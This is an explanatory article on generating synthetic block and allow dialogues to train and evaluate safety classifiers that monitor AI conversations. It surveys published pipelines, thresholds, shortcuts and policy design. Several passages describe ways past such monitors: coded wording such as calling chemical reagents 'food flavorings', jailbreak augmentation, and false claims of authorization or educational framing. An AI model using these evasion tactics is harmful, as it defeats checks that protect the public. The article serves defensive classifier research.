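# Generating Block and Allow Dialogues to Train and Test Safety Classifiers

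## Safety classifiers and the dialogues they learn from

A safety classifier is a model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI model and outputs a score for whether to block it. It usually runs as a separate, smaller system beside the model that answers, and it applies a policy, the developer's written rules on what to block and allow. Several research groups call such a policy a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced one such system, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A classifier can learn rules like these from labelled examples, and other language models now write many of those examples.

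When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send some requests, on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, and warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. By the end of November, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), which quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

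### Request, answer or whole exchange

Some classifiers read only the request, some only the answer, and some both. The choice matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question breaks no rule, but the answer counts as criminal planning. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, therefore treats judging the request and judging the answer as separate tasks, with a different instruction for each. Of the 13,997 requests and their answers in its training data, human labellers marked 6,769 requests and 7,447 answers as unsafe, so at least 678 acceptable requests received an unacceptable answer.

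A classifier that reads only the request can act before the main model starts writing, but the request doesn't show how detailed the answer will be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). Training pushes each score towards the label of the finished answer, so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

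Some harmful answers look innocent when read without the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", a code that can be understood only by reading the request that set it up. Anthropic replaced its two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In tests by human attackers, this cut successful attempts by more than half but used 50% more compute. To bring compute use back down, Anthropic added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious.

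### Block and allow dialogues

An exchange classifier needs labeled examples of whole exchanges. A block dialogue is a request that the policy forbids, followed by an answer that fulfills the request. An allow dialogue is a request that the policy permits, followed by a helpful answer. For example, under a policy against breaking into other people's accounts, a mild block dialogue might have a man ask how to read his ex-girlfriend's email without her noticing, and the assistant explain how. In an allow dialogue on the same subject, a woman might ask how to tell whether anyone else has been logging in to her email, and the assistant might explain where to find the list of recent logins.

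The block dialogue contains a compliant answer rather than a refusal because a refusal is harmless text. If refusals followed every forbidden request in the training data, the classifier would have no examples of the answers it exists to stop, and it might well learn to treat refusals as the sign of trouble. Developers therefore have a helpful-only model write these dialogues. Such a model complies with requests and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained classifiers on tens of thousands of dialogues in this two-message form.

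### Scores, thresholds and errors

Martin and Roger's classifiers are ordinary language models with a question attached. The prompt contains the policy and the dialogue, and asks for a "1" to block or a "0" to allow. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the score can come straight from those probabilities:

score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. *ShieldGemma* (2024) presents a family of classifiers from Google that compute a score in much the same way from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No".

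The developer then picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A false positive is a permitted conversation that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a forbidden one that it allows. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are forbidden.

| Threshold | Forbidden, blocked | Forbidden, allowed (false negatives) | Permitted, blocked (false positives) | Permitted, allowed |
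|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 9,880 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 198 | 9,702 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 990 | 8,910 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 catches 28 more forbidden conversations and blocks 970 more permitted ones. The false positive rate, which is the share of permitted conversations that the classifier blocks, rises from 0.2% to 10%. Permitted conversations outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1 here, so 990 of the 1,088 conversations blocked at the 0.2 threshold are mistakes.

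The right threshold depends on which kind of error does more harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting more false positives to miss fewer dangerous requests. Users complained, and by September Anthropic was promising 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The threshold also depends on what happens after the classifier flags a request. The first classifier in Anthropic's two-stage design, which uses little compute, can run at a fairly high false positive rate because it only sends flagged requests on for a second check.

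Researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare classifiers without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of forbidden conversations that the classifier catches against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every forbidden conversation scores higher than every permitted one.

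The AUC is limited for this purpose because nine tenths of the curve's horizontal axis covers false positive rates above 10%, where hardly anybody would run a product. Two classifiers with nearly the same AUC can perform very differently at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use logAUC, which covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Its logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

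### Why real conversations are not enough

Forbidden requests are rare in logs of real conversations, the obvious source of training examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, reports self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At the second rate, finding a thousand examples would take about six million prompts. The team partly solved this by sending labellers the prompts that an earlier version of the classifier had scored as suspicious or uncertain. In every category, this found at least ten times as much undesired content as random sampling.

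That method needs an earlier version of the classifier, which a new policy doesn't have because nobody has labelled anything according to its rules yet. Markov and colleagues call this a "cold start". For categories such as self-harm, they had GPT-3, an early large language model, write the first examples. Staff filled in a template with random details (who narrates, when it happened, a word that has to appear) and then labelled the texts GPT-3 wrote.

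Logs are also private. For privacy and legal reasons, OpenAI's team could not share its test set of production traffic. Sharma and colleagues collected even their harmless examples from outside contractors instead of using production data.

Real conversations are still necessary. Markov and colleagues measured how well their classifier found hateful content in production traffic, using a metric related to AUC that is stricter when the target is rare (1 is again perfect). The classifier scored 0.417 when trained on public data alone, 0.551 with 69,000 synthetic examples added, and 0.843 with a further 60,000 labelled production examples.

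In another experiment, they generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set held and took each label from the instruction, so anything generated from a prompt for undesired text counted as undesired. Performance fell, and the team suspected that noise in the synthetic data had caused the drop. The result may not carry over to present generators, because the text was from the GPT-3 era and the project already had plenty of good human labels. Martin and Roger's pipeline also starts from the label in the instruction, but it uses newer models and checks each dialogue afterwards.

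### Shortcuts

A classifier can label its training data correctly by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that data but is not what the policy is about. Markov and colleagues noticed that their model could score the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The likely cause was that 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful, which made the phrase a good predictor of the label regardless of the rest of the sentence.

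To counter similar faults, researchers changed the data. They took templates that called a subject selfish or foolish and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. They labeled the sentences about people hateful and the sentences about objects safe, so neither the insult nor the subject alone was enough to determine the label.

Synthetic dialogues can introduce their own shortcuts. If the generator (the model that writes them) makes forbidden requests blunt and permitted ones polite, a classifier can tell them apart by tone alone, both in training and in any test set from the same generator. It will then look accurate but may miss forbidden requests that are phrased politely.

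Martin and Roger link two further failures to shortcuts. In the first, which they call overflowing, a model they trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In the second, sticking, they asked a model trained to classify harms whether the user was French, and it kept answering yes to the kinds of harm from its training. In both cases the training examples overrode the written instruction. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected this.

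### From templates to policies

OpenAI's staff wrote their templates by hand. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), from Google, instead used a language model to list harmful concepts, text formats and regions of the world. A later step combined these into prompts, such as a request for a social media post about spraying graffiti on a statue in Florence. The method was designed to test new applications, so it produced adversarial prompts but no labelled pairs of block and allow dialogues.

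Llama Guard followed a month later with training data that was only partly synthetic. The requests came from an existing Anthropic dataset, and one of Meta's models wrote the answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled everything.

In 2024 ShieldGemma's developers used the AART recipes to generate training data. They generated 100,000 examples, added 20,000 more varied or more difficult ones and 14,000 from the Anthropic dataset, and picked 15,000 of the total for labelling. Three people rated each example, and the majority rating became the label. Human labels were needed because the generator did not reliably produce what the prompt asked for. For example, when the developers wanted hate speech about chefs, it wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are.

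In 2025, Sharma and colleagues started from a written policy, which they call a constitution. It lists permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, and a helpful-only model writes requests and answers for both. When the rules change, the developer can generate new training data from the new text. The paper leaves out some details to protect the system. Martin and Roger reuse its constitution on chemical weapons and print their own pipeline's prompts in full.

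## How one pipeline turns a policy into labelled dialogues

Martin and Roger used the same four-stage pipeline to build two datasets, one on cybercrime and one on chemical weapons. In the first stage, a model writes short descriptions of users and situations. In the second, it combines them into dialogues, some that a classifier should block and some that it should allow. A stronger model then grades each dialogue, and a filter removes dialogues based on the grades. Every prompt contains the full policy and asks for output in JSON, a format that programs can read, so nobody has to copy text between stages.

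The appendix on the pipeline contains the prompts but no finished dialogues, so the following example of how the stages fit together is hypothetical. Someone who runs IT for a small accounting firm has a question about a former employee's account. The cybercrime policy forbids unauthorized account access and spying on people, but it permits defending systems and doing authorized work. The policy could forbid or permit the question, depending on what the person wants to do with the account.

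### Stage 1: personas and scenarios

The first prompt has the model write ten one-sentence personas of people who might use the chat service. The personas should be varied and fairly open-ended, and each should work for both block and allow dialogues, so that the type of user doesn't give away the label. The prompt excludes clichés that clearly belong on one side, such as a criminal hacker or a professor of computer security, and specifies people who resemble the service's real users. A suitable persona would be "a self-taught IT manager at a 30-person accounting firm who looks after everyone's laptops and accounts", who has ordinary reasons to ask about accounts every week and plenty of chances to misuse them.

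Martin and Roger used a separate prompt to generate scenarios, the specific situations that the dialogues will be about. The prompt has a slot for the case, block or allow, and they generated 100 scenarios for each. The scenarios should not be too similar and should avoid the grey area, where careful readers of the policy would disagree about the label. An allow scenario might be "closing a former employee's account and passing her work email to the colleague who takes over". A block scenario might be "secretly reading a former employee's private email through an account she left open on an office laptop".

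The pipeline later combines every persona with every scenario, which makes 2,000 pairs. Some will fit badly because the scenario prompt doesn't mention the personas. For example, if another of the ten personas is a retired teacher, the generator has to invent a reason for that person to close an employee's account.

The pairs are meant to keep the dialogues varied, because a language model given the same prompt many times starts to repeat itself. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5 mini for a batch of five exam questions in each of 200 new conversations. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging the figure was 4%, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject.

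To prevent near-duplicates, Lingo and Chhajer keep a record of everything the model has produced. Each new prompt lists recent ideas and overused themes to avoid, and a filter rejects any idea that is too close to a stored one. This reduced near-duplicates to zero. Martin and Roger describe no such record. They rely on giving the generator a different combination of persona and scenario each time, which varies the prompt but still produces many dialogues about each scenario. Their final dataset has 46,623 dialogues and 200 scenarios, an average of 233 dialogues per scenario and more than 4,600 per persona. Lingo and Chhajer argue that a classifier trained on a thousand paraphrases of 50 ideas learns only those 50 ideas. If they are right, the number of scenarios is a better measure of the dataset's coverage than the number of dialogues.

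Other developers start from much longer lists. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight safety classifier, reports 46 policy files divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Its developers generate training data for each subcategory. The list is longer mostly because HaloGuard covers a wider range of topics, from defamation to animal cruelty. It averages 64 subcategories per policy file, fewer than the 200 scenarios that Martin and Roger generated from a single policy. These counts are only roughly comparable, because one subcategory could cover many specific scenarios.

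### Stage 2: dialogues

The second-stage prompt contains the policy, one persona, one scenario, the case (block or allow) and instructions to write 15 dialogues, each with one request and one response. The requests should suit both the persona and the scenario, sound human and vary in style, with the typos and unclear phrasing of real people. Each response should fall on the same side of the policy as its request, so responses in the block case should be detailed, step-by-step answers, not refusals. The prompt also repeats the instruction to avoid grey areas.

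Given the IT manager and the allow scenario, one of the 15 requests might be "hi one of our accountants left friday, how do i close her acount but keep the emails?? someone else is taking her clients". A helpful response would resemble Microsoft's advice to administrators, which is to block the former employee from signing in, then save her mailbox and forward new messages to a colleague, and delete the account last. Administrators can still restore the account for 30 days after deleting it.

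With the same IT manager and the block scenario, a request might be, "the accountant who left is still loged in to her own email on our laptop. how do i read it without her noticing". The response would give step-by-step instructions. The firm owns the laptop but not the email account, and the policy lists the wish to avoid being noticed among its reasons to block.

The generator receives the intended label, block or allow, and then writes the request and the response together. Sharma and colleagues instead generate the requests first and the answers separately. They then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and adding jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Martin and Roger's four stages include no such step, so in their basic dataset people ask openly for what they want. For a separate experiment, they added text to the requests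 to try to fool the classifier.

Asking for 15 dialogues at a time cuts the number of calls to the generator from 60,000 to 4,000. It probably also makes the dialogues more varied, because the model can take account of what it has already written in the same reply. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025) tested this in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, using software requirements (short statements of what a program has to do). They had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, write requirements either one or 20 at a time, then trained classifiers on each set and tested them on real requirements.

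Writing 20 at a time reduced repeated phrasing by 25–28% and raised the classifiers' F1 scores on all four tasks, by between 6 and 43.8 points. F1 combines the share of relevant items a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and a perfect score is 1, or 100 points. The biggest gain was in recognizing security requirements, where the score rose from 0.325 to 0.763. The effect may well be smaller in Martin and Roger's pipeline, which uses longer texts and already changes the persona and scenario from call to call.

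The request for typos addresses the tendency of models trained as assistants to write clean, complete sentences even when playing a user. For *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues prompted several assistant models to write users' messages and explicitly told them to keep the messages short and make occasional typos. A detector of AI-written text gave these messages, on average, a 0–3% chance of being human, compared with 90% for messages from real users. Smaller models that the team trained on the users' side of real conversations scored about 80%. The assistant models also varied their vocabulary less than real users did.

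Prompting for typos may therefore not be enough to make synthetic requests look real. The classifier would then learn from an artificial style of writing that is rare in actual use. This style wouldn't necessarily become a shortcut for telling block requests from allow requests, because the same generator writes both and they would share it.

### Stages 3 and 4: grading and filtering

In the third stage, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, reads each dialogue along with the policy and answers six yes-or-no questions. The grading prompt leaves out the persona, the scenario and the intended label, so the grader has to judge the dialogue by its text alone. The first question is about the response, and the other five are about what the user is trying to do. For the two example dialogues, the answers should come out like this:

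| Question | Secretly reading her private email (block) | Closing her work account (allow) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response violate the policy? | Yes | No |
| Is the user trying to gain, expand or abuse access without clear permission? | Yes | No |
| Is the user trying to trick someone out of money, login details or other value? | No | No |
| Does the user want harmful code or instructions for large-scale disruption? | No | No |
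| Is the user trying to obtain, expose or track personal data without consent? | Yes | No |
| Is the user's main aim defensive, educational, compliant or clearly authorized? | No | Yes |

Martin and Roger compare these answers with the intended label to measure how well the generator worked. In the fourth stage, they use the answers to filter the dialogues, but they don't give the exact rule. The simplest rule would use only the first question, keeping block dialogues if the response violates the policy and allow dialogues if it doesn't. A stricter rule could also use the answers to the questions about the user.

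The choice of rule affects what ends up in the dataset. Suppose the IT manager asks how to read the former employee's private email unnoticed, and the generator mistakenly has the assistant suggest logging her out instead. A rule based on the response would drop this dialogue from the block side because the response is harmless, while a rule based on the user's aim would keep it because the request is forbidden. A rule based on the response would also remove refusals from the block side automatically, since a refusal doesn't violate the policy. Martin and Roger mention that they removed any refusals, but they don't specify at which stage.

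The questions also fit the cybercrime dataset much better than the chemical one. Four of the six concern unauthorized access, fraud, disruptive tools and privacy, which are the main subjects of the cybercrime policy. These four would help little in grading a dialogue on chemical weapons, which would depend mostly on the first question. The appendix contains only this grading prompt, so it is unclear whether Martin and Roger used different questions for the chemical data.

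### Where the numbers don't add up

The largest number of dialogues that the pipeline could produce is:

10 personas × 200 scenarios × 2 cases × 15 dialogues = 60,000

The generator produced 53,333 dialogues, 89% of the maximum. Martin and Roger don't explain the shortfall of 6,667, but models sometimes return fewer items than the prompt asks for, or a list that a program can't read. Since 53,333 is not a multiple of 15, at least one call must have contributed a number other than 15. The filter then removed 6,710 dialogues, about one in eight, and left 46,623.

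The maximum of 60,000 counts every scenario twice, once for each case, which is surprising because the scenario prompt produces separate lists for block and allow. If each scenario were used only for the case it was written for, each list of 100 could yield at most 15,000 dialogues (10 × 100 × 15). That would make 30,000 in total, far fewer than the generator produced. The figures therefore imply that the generator also wrote allow dialogues from block scenarios, and vice versa. Martin and Roger write that they generated dialogues for every combination of persona, scenario and category, but they don't explain how a scenario can be used for the opposite case. Having 200 scenarios for each case would also give a maximum of 60,000, but they specify 100.

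In the example, the generator would receive the scenario about secretly reading a former employee's private email and an instruction to write allow dialogues. To follow both, it would have to change what the user wants. The IT manager might ask how to sign her out of her private email, without opening any of it, before somebody else gets the laptop. This dialogue and the original block dialogue would form a matched pair, with the same topic and vocabulary but different intent. Conversely, to write a block dialogue, the generator could turn the scenario about closing her work account into a request to keep the account open and send messages in her name.

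Such pairs could be valuable, because a classifier can't tell them apart by topic. But the generator might fail to reconcile the scenario with the case and write a dialogue that doesn't fit its label. If the filter removes dialogues whose grades contradict the intended label, the counts limit how often that can have happened. At most 30,000 of the dialogues produced can come from scenarios used for their own case, so at least 23,333 must come from scenarios used for the opposite case. Even if all 6,710 rejected dialogues were among those 23,333, 71% would have passed. The generator must therefore usually have made the scenario fit, although nobody has reported how natural the resulting dialogues look.

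The size of the final dataset is also uncertain. In their main list of datasets, Martin and Roger give 50,000 dialogues for cybercrime and 50,000 for chemical weapons, but in describing the pipeline they give only one set of counts and don't specify which dataset it belongs to. The simplest explanation is rounding, since both 53,333 and 46,623 round to 50,000. Elsewhere, they report training a model on 42,000 cybercrime dialogues, which is about 90% of 46,623. The counts may therefore describe the cybercrime dataset, with a tenth set aside for testing, but this is a guess. In any case, 42,000 is well above 30,000, so the cybercrime scenarios can't have served only their own case if there were 100 of each.

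Martin and Roger are also inconsistent about which model did what. They write that they used a helpful-only model for the first three stages to avoid refusals, but they name Claude Opus 4.5 as the grader in the third. They may have been counting the prompts for personas, scenarios and dialogues as three stages. Those are the steps that involve writing, numbered 1a, 1b and 2 in the appendix.

The grader could instead have been a special version of Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, a report on its abilities and safety tests, mentions several helpful-only versions that the company evaluated during training. Anyone repeating the work would need to know which version graded the dialogues, because the public version had been through safety training. They would also need to know which model wrote the dialogues, and the appendix doesn't name it.

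### Three kinds of ambiguity

Martin and Roger ask for ambiguous personas and unclear wording, but they try to exclude grey-area requests. The three are easy to confuse because each involves some doubt about what the user intends.

An ambiguous persona is a person who could plausibly make both permitted and forbidden requests, such as the IT manager. Each request can still be clearly permitted or forbidden. Secretly reading somebody's private email violates the policy whoever asks about it, while closing a former employee's work account is allowed. The classifier is given only the dialogue, where the persona may show up as a detail ("our laptop") or not at all.

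Unclear wording makes a request harder to follow. "How do i close her acount but keep the emails??" is badly typed, but it leaves little doubt about what the IT manager wants or whether the policy permits it.

A request can fall in a grey area even when it is perfectly worded and the user's situation is fully known. Suppose the IT manager explains, in flawless English, that the firm's owner wants to search the former employee's work mailbox to find out whether she contacted clients about her new job. This looks like authorized work because the firm runs the mailbox and the owner has approved the search, but it also looks like surveillance because it targets a particular person without her knowledge. Two careful readers of the policy could reach different answers, and more detail about the IT manager wouldn't help them agree.

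The instruction to avoid such requests appears in the prompts for scenarios and dialogues, but not in the one for personas. The policy does include three pairs of "gray area" examples, each with the correct label. For example, a request for hacking tools is labelled block, while a question about which tools security professionals use is labelled allow. Martin and Roger give these examples to the generator but leave them out of the prompt they later give their classifier.

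Unclear wording can turn a clear case into a grey one. The prompt for dialogues calls for both unclear requests and clear-cut cases, so the generator has to make the wording vague while keeping the purpose clear. It could easily produce something like "how do i get into lisas account, she left friday". An IT manager might write this when handing over a colleague's work or when snooping on her, and the pipeline would attach whichever label it had assigned in advance.

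When a request is ambiguous, the response can determine the dialogue's label. The dialogue belongs on the allow side if the response explains how to transfer a mailbox to a colleague, and on the block side if it explains how to hide a login from the account's owner. Martin and Roger's classifiers can use this information because they read both messages. If a classifier read only requests, its training data could contain the same request under both labels, with no text to distinguish them.

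## What the policy has to say about permitted requests

Martin and Roger's generator works from the policy and a few lines of instructions, so whatever it writes about permitted requests has to come from those or from its training. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls a policy used this way a "generative specification" and contrasts it with a list of topics. A list is enough for sorting existing examples. But people discuss fraud or self-harm for both harmful and legitimate reasons, and a list of topics doesn't distinguish between them for a generator. Each HaloGuard policy on a harmful subject therefore also names legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism, legal discussion or support for victims.

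### Two policies compared

Martin and Roger print one policy for each of their datasets:

| Part of the policy | Cybercrime | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What to block | Attacks and unauthorized access, fraud, illegal content, harm to individuals | Acquiring, making, formulating or weaponizing listed chemicals; getting around controls on them; two short notes on laboratories and research |
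| What to allow | Learning about threats, authorized work, defending systems, professional tasks such as compliance | Nothing listed |
| Indicators | Six for blocking, six for allowing | None |
| Worked grey-area examples | Three pairs | None |
| Advice for uncertain cases | Ask about the context; lean towards caution, but assume good faith about ambiguous educational requests | None |

The advice for uncertain cases seems written for a chat assistant, since a classifier can't ask the user questions. Otherwise, the cybercrime policy has plenty of detail for generating scenarios. A generator asked for 100 allow scenarios can spread them across the four permitted groups and check each one against the indicators.

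A generator can infer from the chemical policy only that whatever is missing from the list is allowed. Its training will have covered ordinary questions about pool chlorine and school experiments, but the policy doesn't specify how far a permitted conversation about chemical weapons may go. It flags "any conversation" about the production of a Schedule 1 chemical, the Chemical Weapons Convention's category for substances with few uses other than as weapons. Read literally, that includes a history student's question about which countries manufactured mustard gas in the First World War.

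Martin and Roger describe this as the policy that Sharma and colleagues used, but they print only the half on harmful content. The other half, on harmless content, settles some of these questions. It permits "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons", which probably covers the history student. It also permits "accessing a college laboratory", although the harmful half flags information on how to access chemical laboratories. Martin and Roger may have given their generator both halves, but their prompts have a single slot for the policy, and the text they print for that slot doesn't list any permitted content.

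The harmless policy also contains entries that a generator would be unlikely to produce on its own, such as making counterfeit money or a fake ID. These requests are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons, so this classifier should allow them and leave them to other safeguards. Martin and Roger's cybercrime policy has no entries for harms outside its subject. That may be one reason their cybercrime classifier also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, although they didn't test this explanation.

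Other developers deliberately let the generator decide what is allowed. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a set of classifiers for AI agents, 74 open-source models each received the definition of a risk and wrote pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording. If the definition covers only the risk, each model has to determine what counts as harmless. Using 74 models should at least keep any one model's mistakes from dominating the data.

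### Silence and claims as evidence

A policy can describe permitted requests fully and still mislead a generator through its indicators. For example, the cybercrime policy counts "no authorization stated" as a reason to block. Someone who writes "my dad forgot the pin for his tablet, how do i get in" is probably helping, but doesn't mention having permission because people asking for help rarely do. Someone who wanted to read his father's messages could send the same sentence.

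Silence about authorization is evidence that a request is forbidden only to the extent that it is more common among forbidden requests than permitted ones. Suppose that 95% of forbidden requests and 90% of permitted ones don't mention authorization. Silence is then only 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 times as common among forbidden requests, so it is very weak evidence. Now suppose that the generator, having read the indicators, mentions authorization in 80% of its allow dialogues. In the training data, silence becomes 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 times as common among block dialogues, and the classifier learns to treat it as a strong warning sign. These percentages are invented. Martin and Roger don't report how many of their allow dialogues mention authorization, but anyone with the dataset could count them. The classifier's prompt also contains these indicators, which could strengthen the effect.

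"Educational framing" has the opposite weakness. The policy counts it as a reason to allow a request and gives "explain how X works" as an example, but anybody can put "explain how" in front of a question. One of the policy's worked pairs blocks a request to intercept other people's traffic on public Wi-Fi and allows a request to explain such attacks and the defenses against them. The allowed request is framed differently and also asks about defenses, but a generator could easily copy only the framing.

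The two indicators can also conflict. For example, "Explain how someone could get past the pin on a tablet" has an educational framing but states no authorization. The policy doesn't rank the indicators, so the generator could write this request for either label. Indicators about the answer are harder to fake. The policy counts complete, working attack code as a reason to block and incomplete snippets for learning as a reason to allow. Claiming to be a student doesn't change which of these the answer contains.

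HaloGuard's developers add claims of authorization or an educational purpose to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the claim itself doesn't predict the label and the classifier has to judge what the person is asking for. This works less well where permission is the only difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. A penetration tester, whom a client pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, asks many of the same questions as a criminal. If the classifier ignores claims of permission, it has to treat the two alike. The cybercrime policy accepts phrases such as "client pentest" as evidence of permission, which helps honest testers but also people who lie about having permission.

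### Writing both sides in advance

Sharma and colleagues' generator writes queries that cover the categories in both the harmful and the harmless policy. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, so the answer classifier gets examples of each. Another model removes any refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.

The team's next step, augmentation, includes translation, paraphrasing and changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and it can combine several such changes. The changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the original label. Finally, the team adds the contractors' harmless examples, a fixed pool unrelated to the policy.

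The harmless policy has three groups of entries:

- **Harmless chemistry:** about 40 entries, including baking, batteries, fireworks and high-school lab procedures.
- **Harmful requests outside chemistry:** fraud, hacking, weapons other than chemical ones, and similar subjects.
- **Harmless requests outside chemistry:** everyday subjects such as gardening advice and study techniques.

The last group ends with some odd entries, including "purification of natural gas" and "developing release systems for a computer program". They make more sense next to the harmful policy, which covers purifying chemicals and developing release systems for weapons. Sharma and colleagues don't explain these entries, but including them would give the classifier harmless examples of the same words, so the words alone would be less useful for identifying harmful requests.

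### Removing the harmless policy

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the synthetic data generated from the harmless policy to find out how much that policy contributed. Both versions kept the contractors' pool, so the comparison measured what harmless data written to mark the policy's boundary added to harmless data in general.

Including the harmless-policy data improved robustness by "over 40%". Robustness means the share of attempts to get forbidden content that the classifier catches while staying within a limit on false positives. The effect would be large either way, but it is unclear whether the gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting value. If robustness started at 50%, it would rise to more than 90% with a gain in percentage points, or more than 70% with a relative gain.

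Examples of permitted requests help a classifier catch forbidden ones. If a classifier gives high scores to many harmless chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false positives within the limit, and the classifier then misses more forbidden requests. Better harmless data lowers the scores of permitted requests, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Sharma and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

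Some of the gain could come from having more training data, because the paper doesn't mention replacing the examples that were removed. A stricter test would have replaced them with an equal number of harmless examples unrelated to the policy.

In a second experiment, they removed the three groups one at a time and retrained the classifiers, again keeping the contractors' pool. Removing any group clearly reduced performance, especially for the answer classifier. No single group mattered most for both the request classifier and the answer classifier. The text gives no percentages for each group, so the experiment supports including all three but doesn't show how to divide effort among them.

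HaloGuard's developers distinguish two kinds of false positives, which suggests that one kind of harmless data might not replace another. "Boundary" false positives are permitted requests that get blocked because they resemble forbidden ones. "Baseline" false positives are ordinary requests that get blocked because of something like unusual formatting or an aggressive tone. Examples close to the policy's edge address the first problem, and a broad range of everyday requests addresses the second. Harmless chemistry requests fit the first role fairly well, as harmless requests outside chemistry do the second. Harmful requests outside chemistry show the classifier which harms it isn't responsible for blocking.

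A developer can also extend the harmless policy after finding mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found subjects that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the harmless policy and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives. But they left out one set of supposedly benign examples, produced by an automated testing process, because the examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

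The finished classifier still had trouble with advanced chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a high-school and college-level test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The harmless policy may be partly responsible, since it mentions high-school chemistry repeatedly but has no entry for graduate study. Sharma and colleagues instead attribute the errors to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult material. This is supported by their finding that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. The two explanations could both be true, and adding graduate-level entries to the policy would be an easy way to test the first.

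### More data and more variation

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on different amounts of their data. Classifiers trained on more data were substantially more robust, as measured by the share of forbidden material they caught at a fixed limit on false positives.

A separate experiment varied the number of transformations used for augmentation. More transformations generally made the classifiers more robust. The experiment used a quarter of the training data, measured in tokens, so even a much smaller dataset benefited from variety.

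Neither result makes up for a gap in the policy. Translating a question about baking soda doesn't change its topic, so if the harmless policy leaves out graduate chemistry, 20 versions of every example will leave it out too. The experiments also used a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the next hour of work is better spent generating data or adding another permitted category.

### Cheap updates and vague rules

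A written policy makes a classifier easy to update. When Anthropic's researchers noticed weaknesses, they edited their policies, generated new data and retrained. Anthropic still used the method of Sharma and colleagues to generate synthetic training data for its later exchange classifiers, with a policy that covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones.

Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, apply the same idea to businesses. Their format, developed at IBM, has separate lists of what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. Their example is a travel assistant whose rules on alcohol need to vary by location. Where adults can legally drink, the sample policy focuses on minors and allows the assistant to give the legal drinking age. Where alcohol is prohibited, another policy forbids any information about alcoholic drinks.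 A tourist's question about local breweries is therefore acceptable only in the first place. To switch policies, the developer only has to swap the file and generate new data.

Writing the file takes more work. Baracaldo and colleagues started with 102 draft policies. Five specialists discussed them and a sixth person decided which to approve, leaving 80. Many of the drafts overlapped, and the approver rejected others because the risks didn't need a policy in that setting. The participants included lawyers, security specialists and AI researchers, whose time costs far more than running a generator. A written policy replaces thousands of small labelling decisions with a much smaller number of difficult ones.

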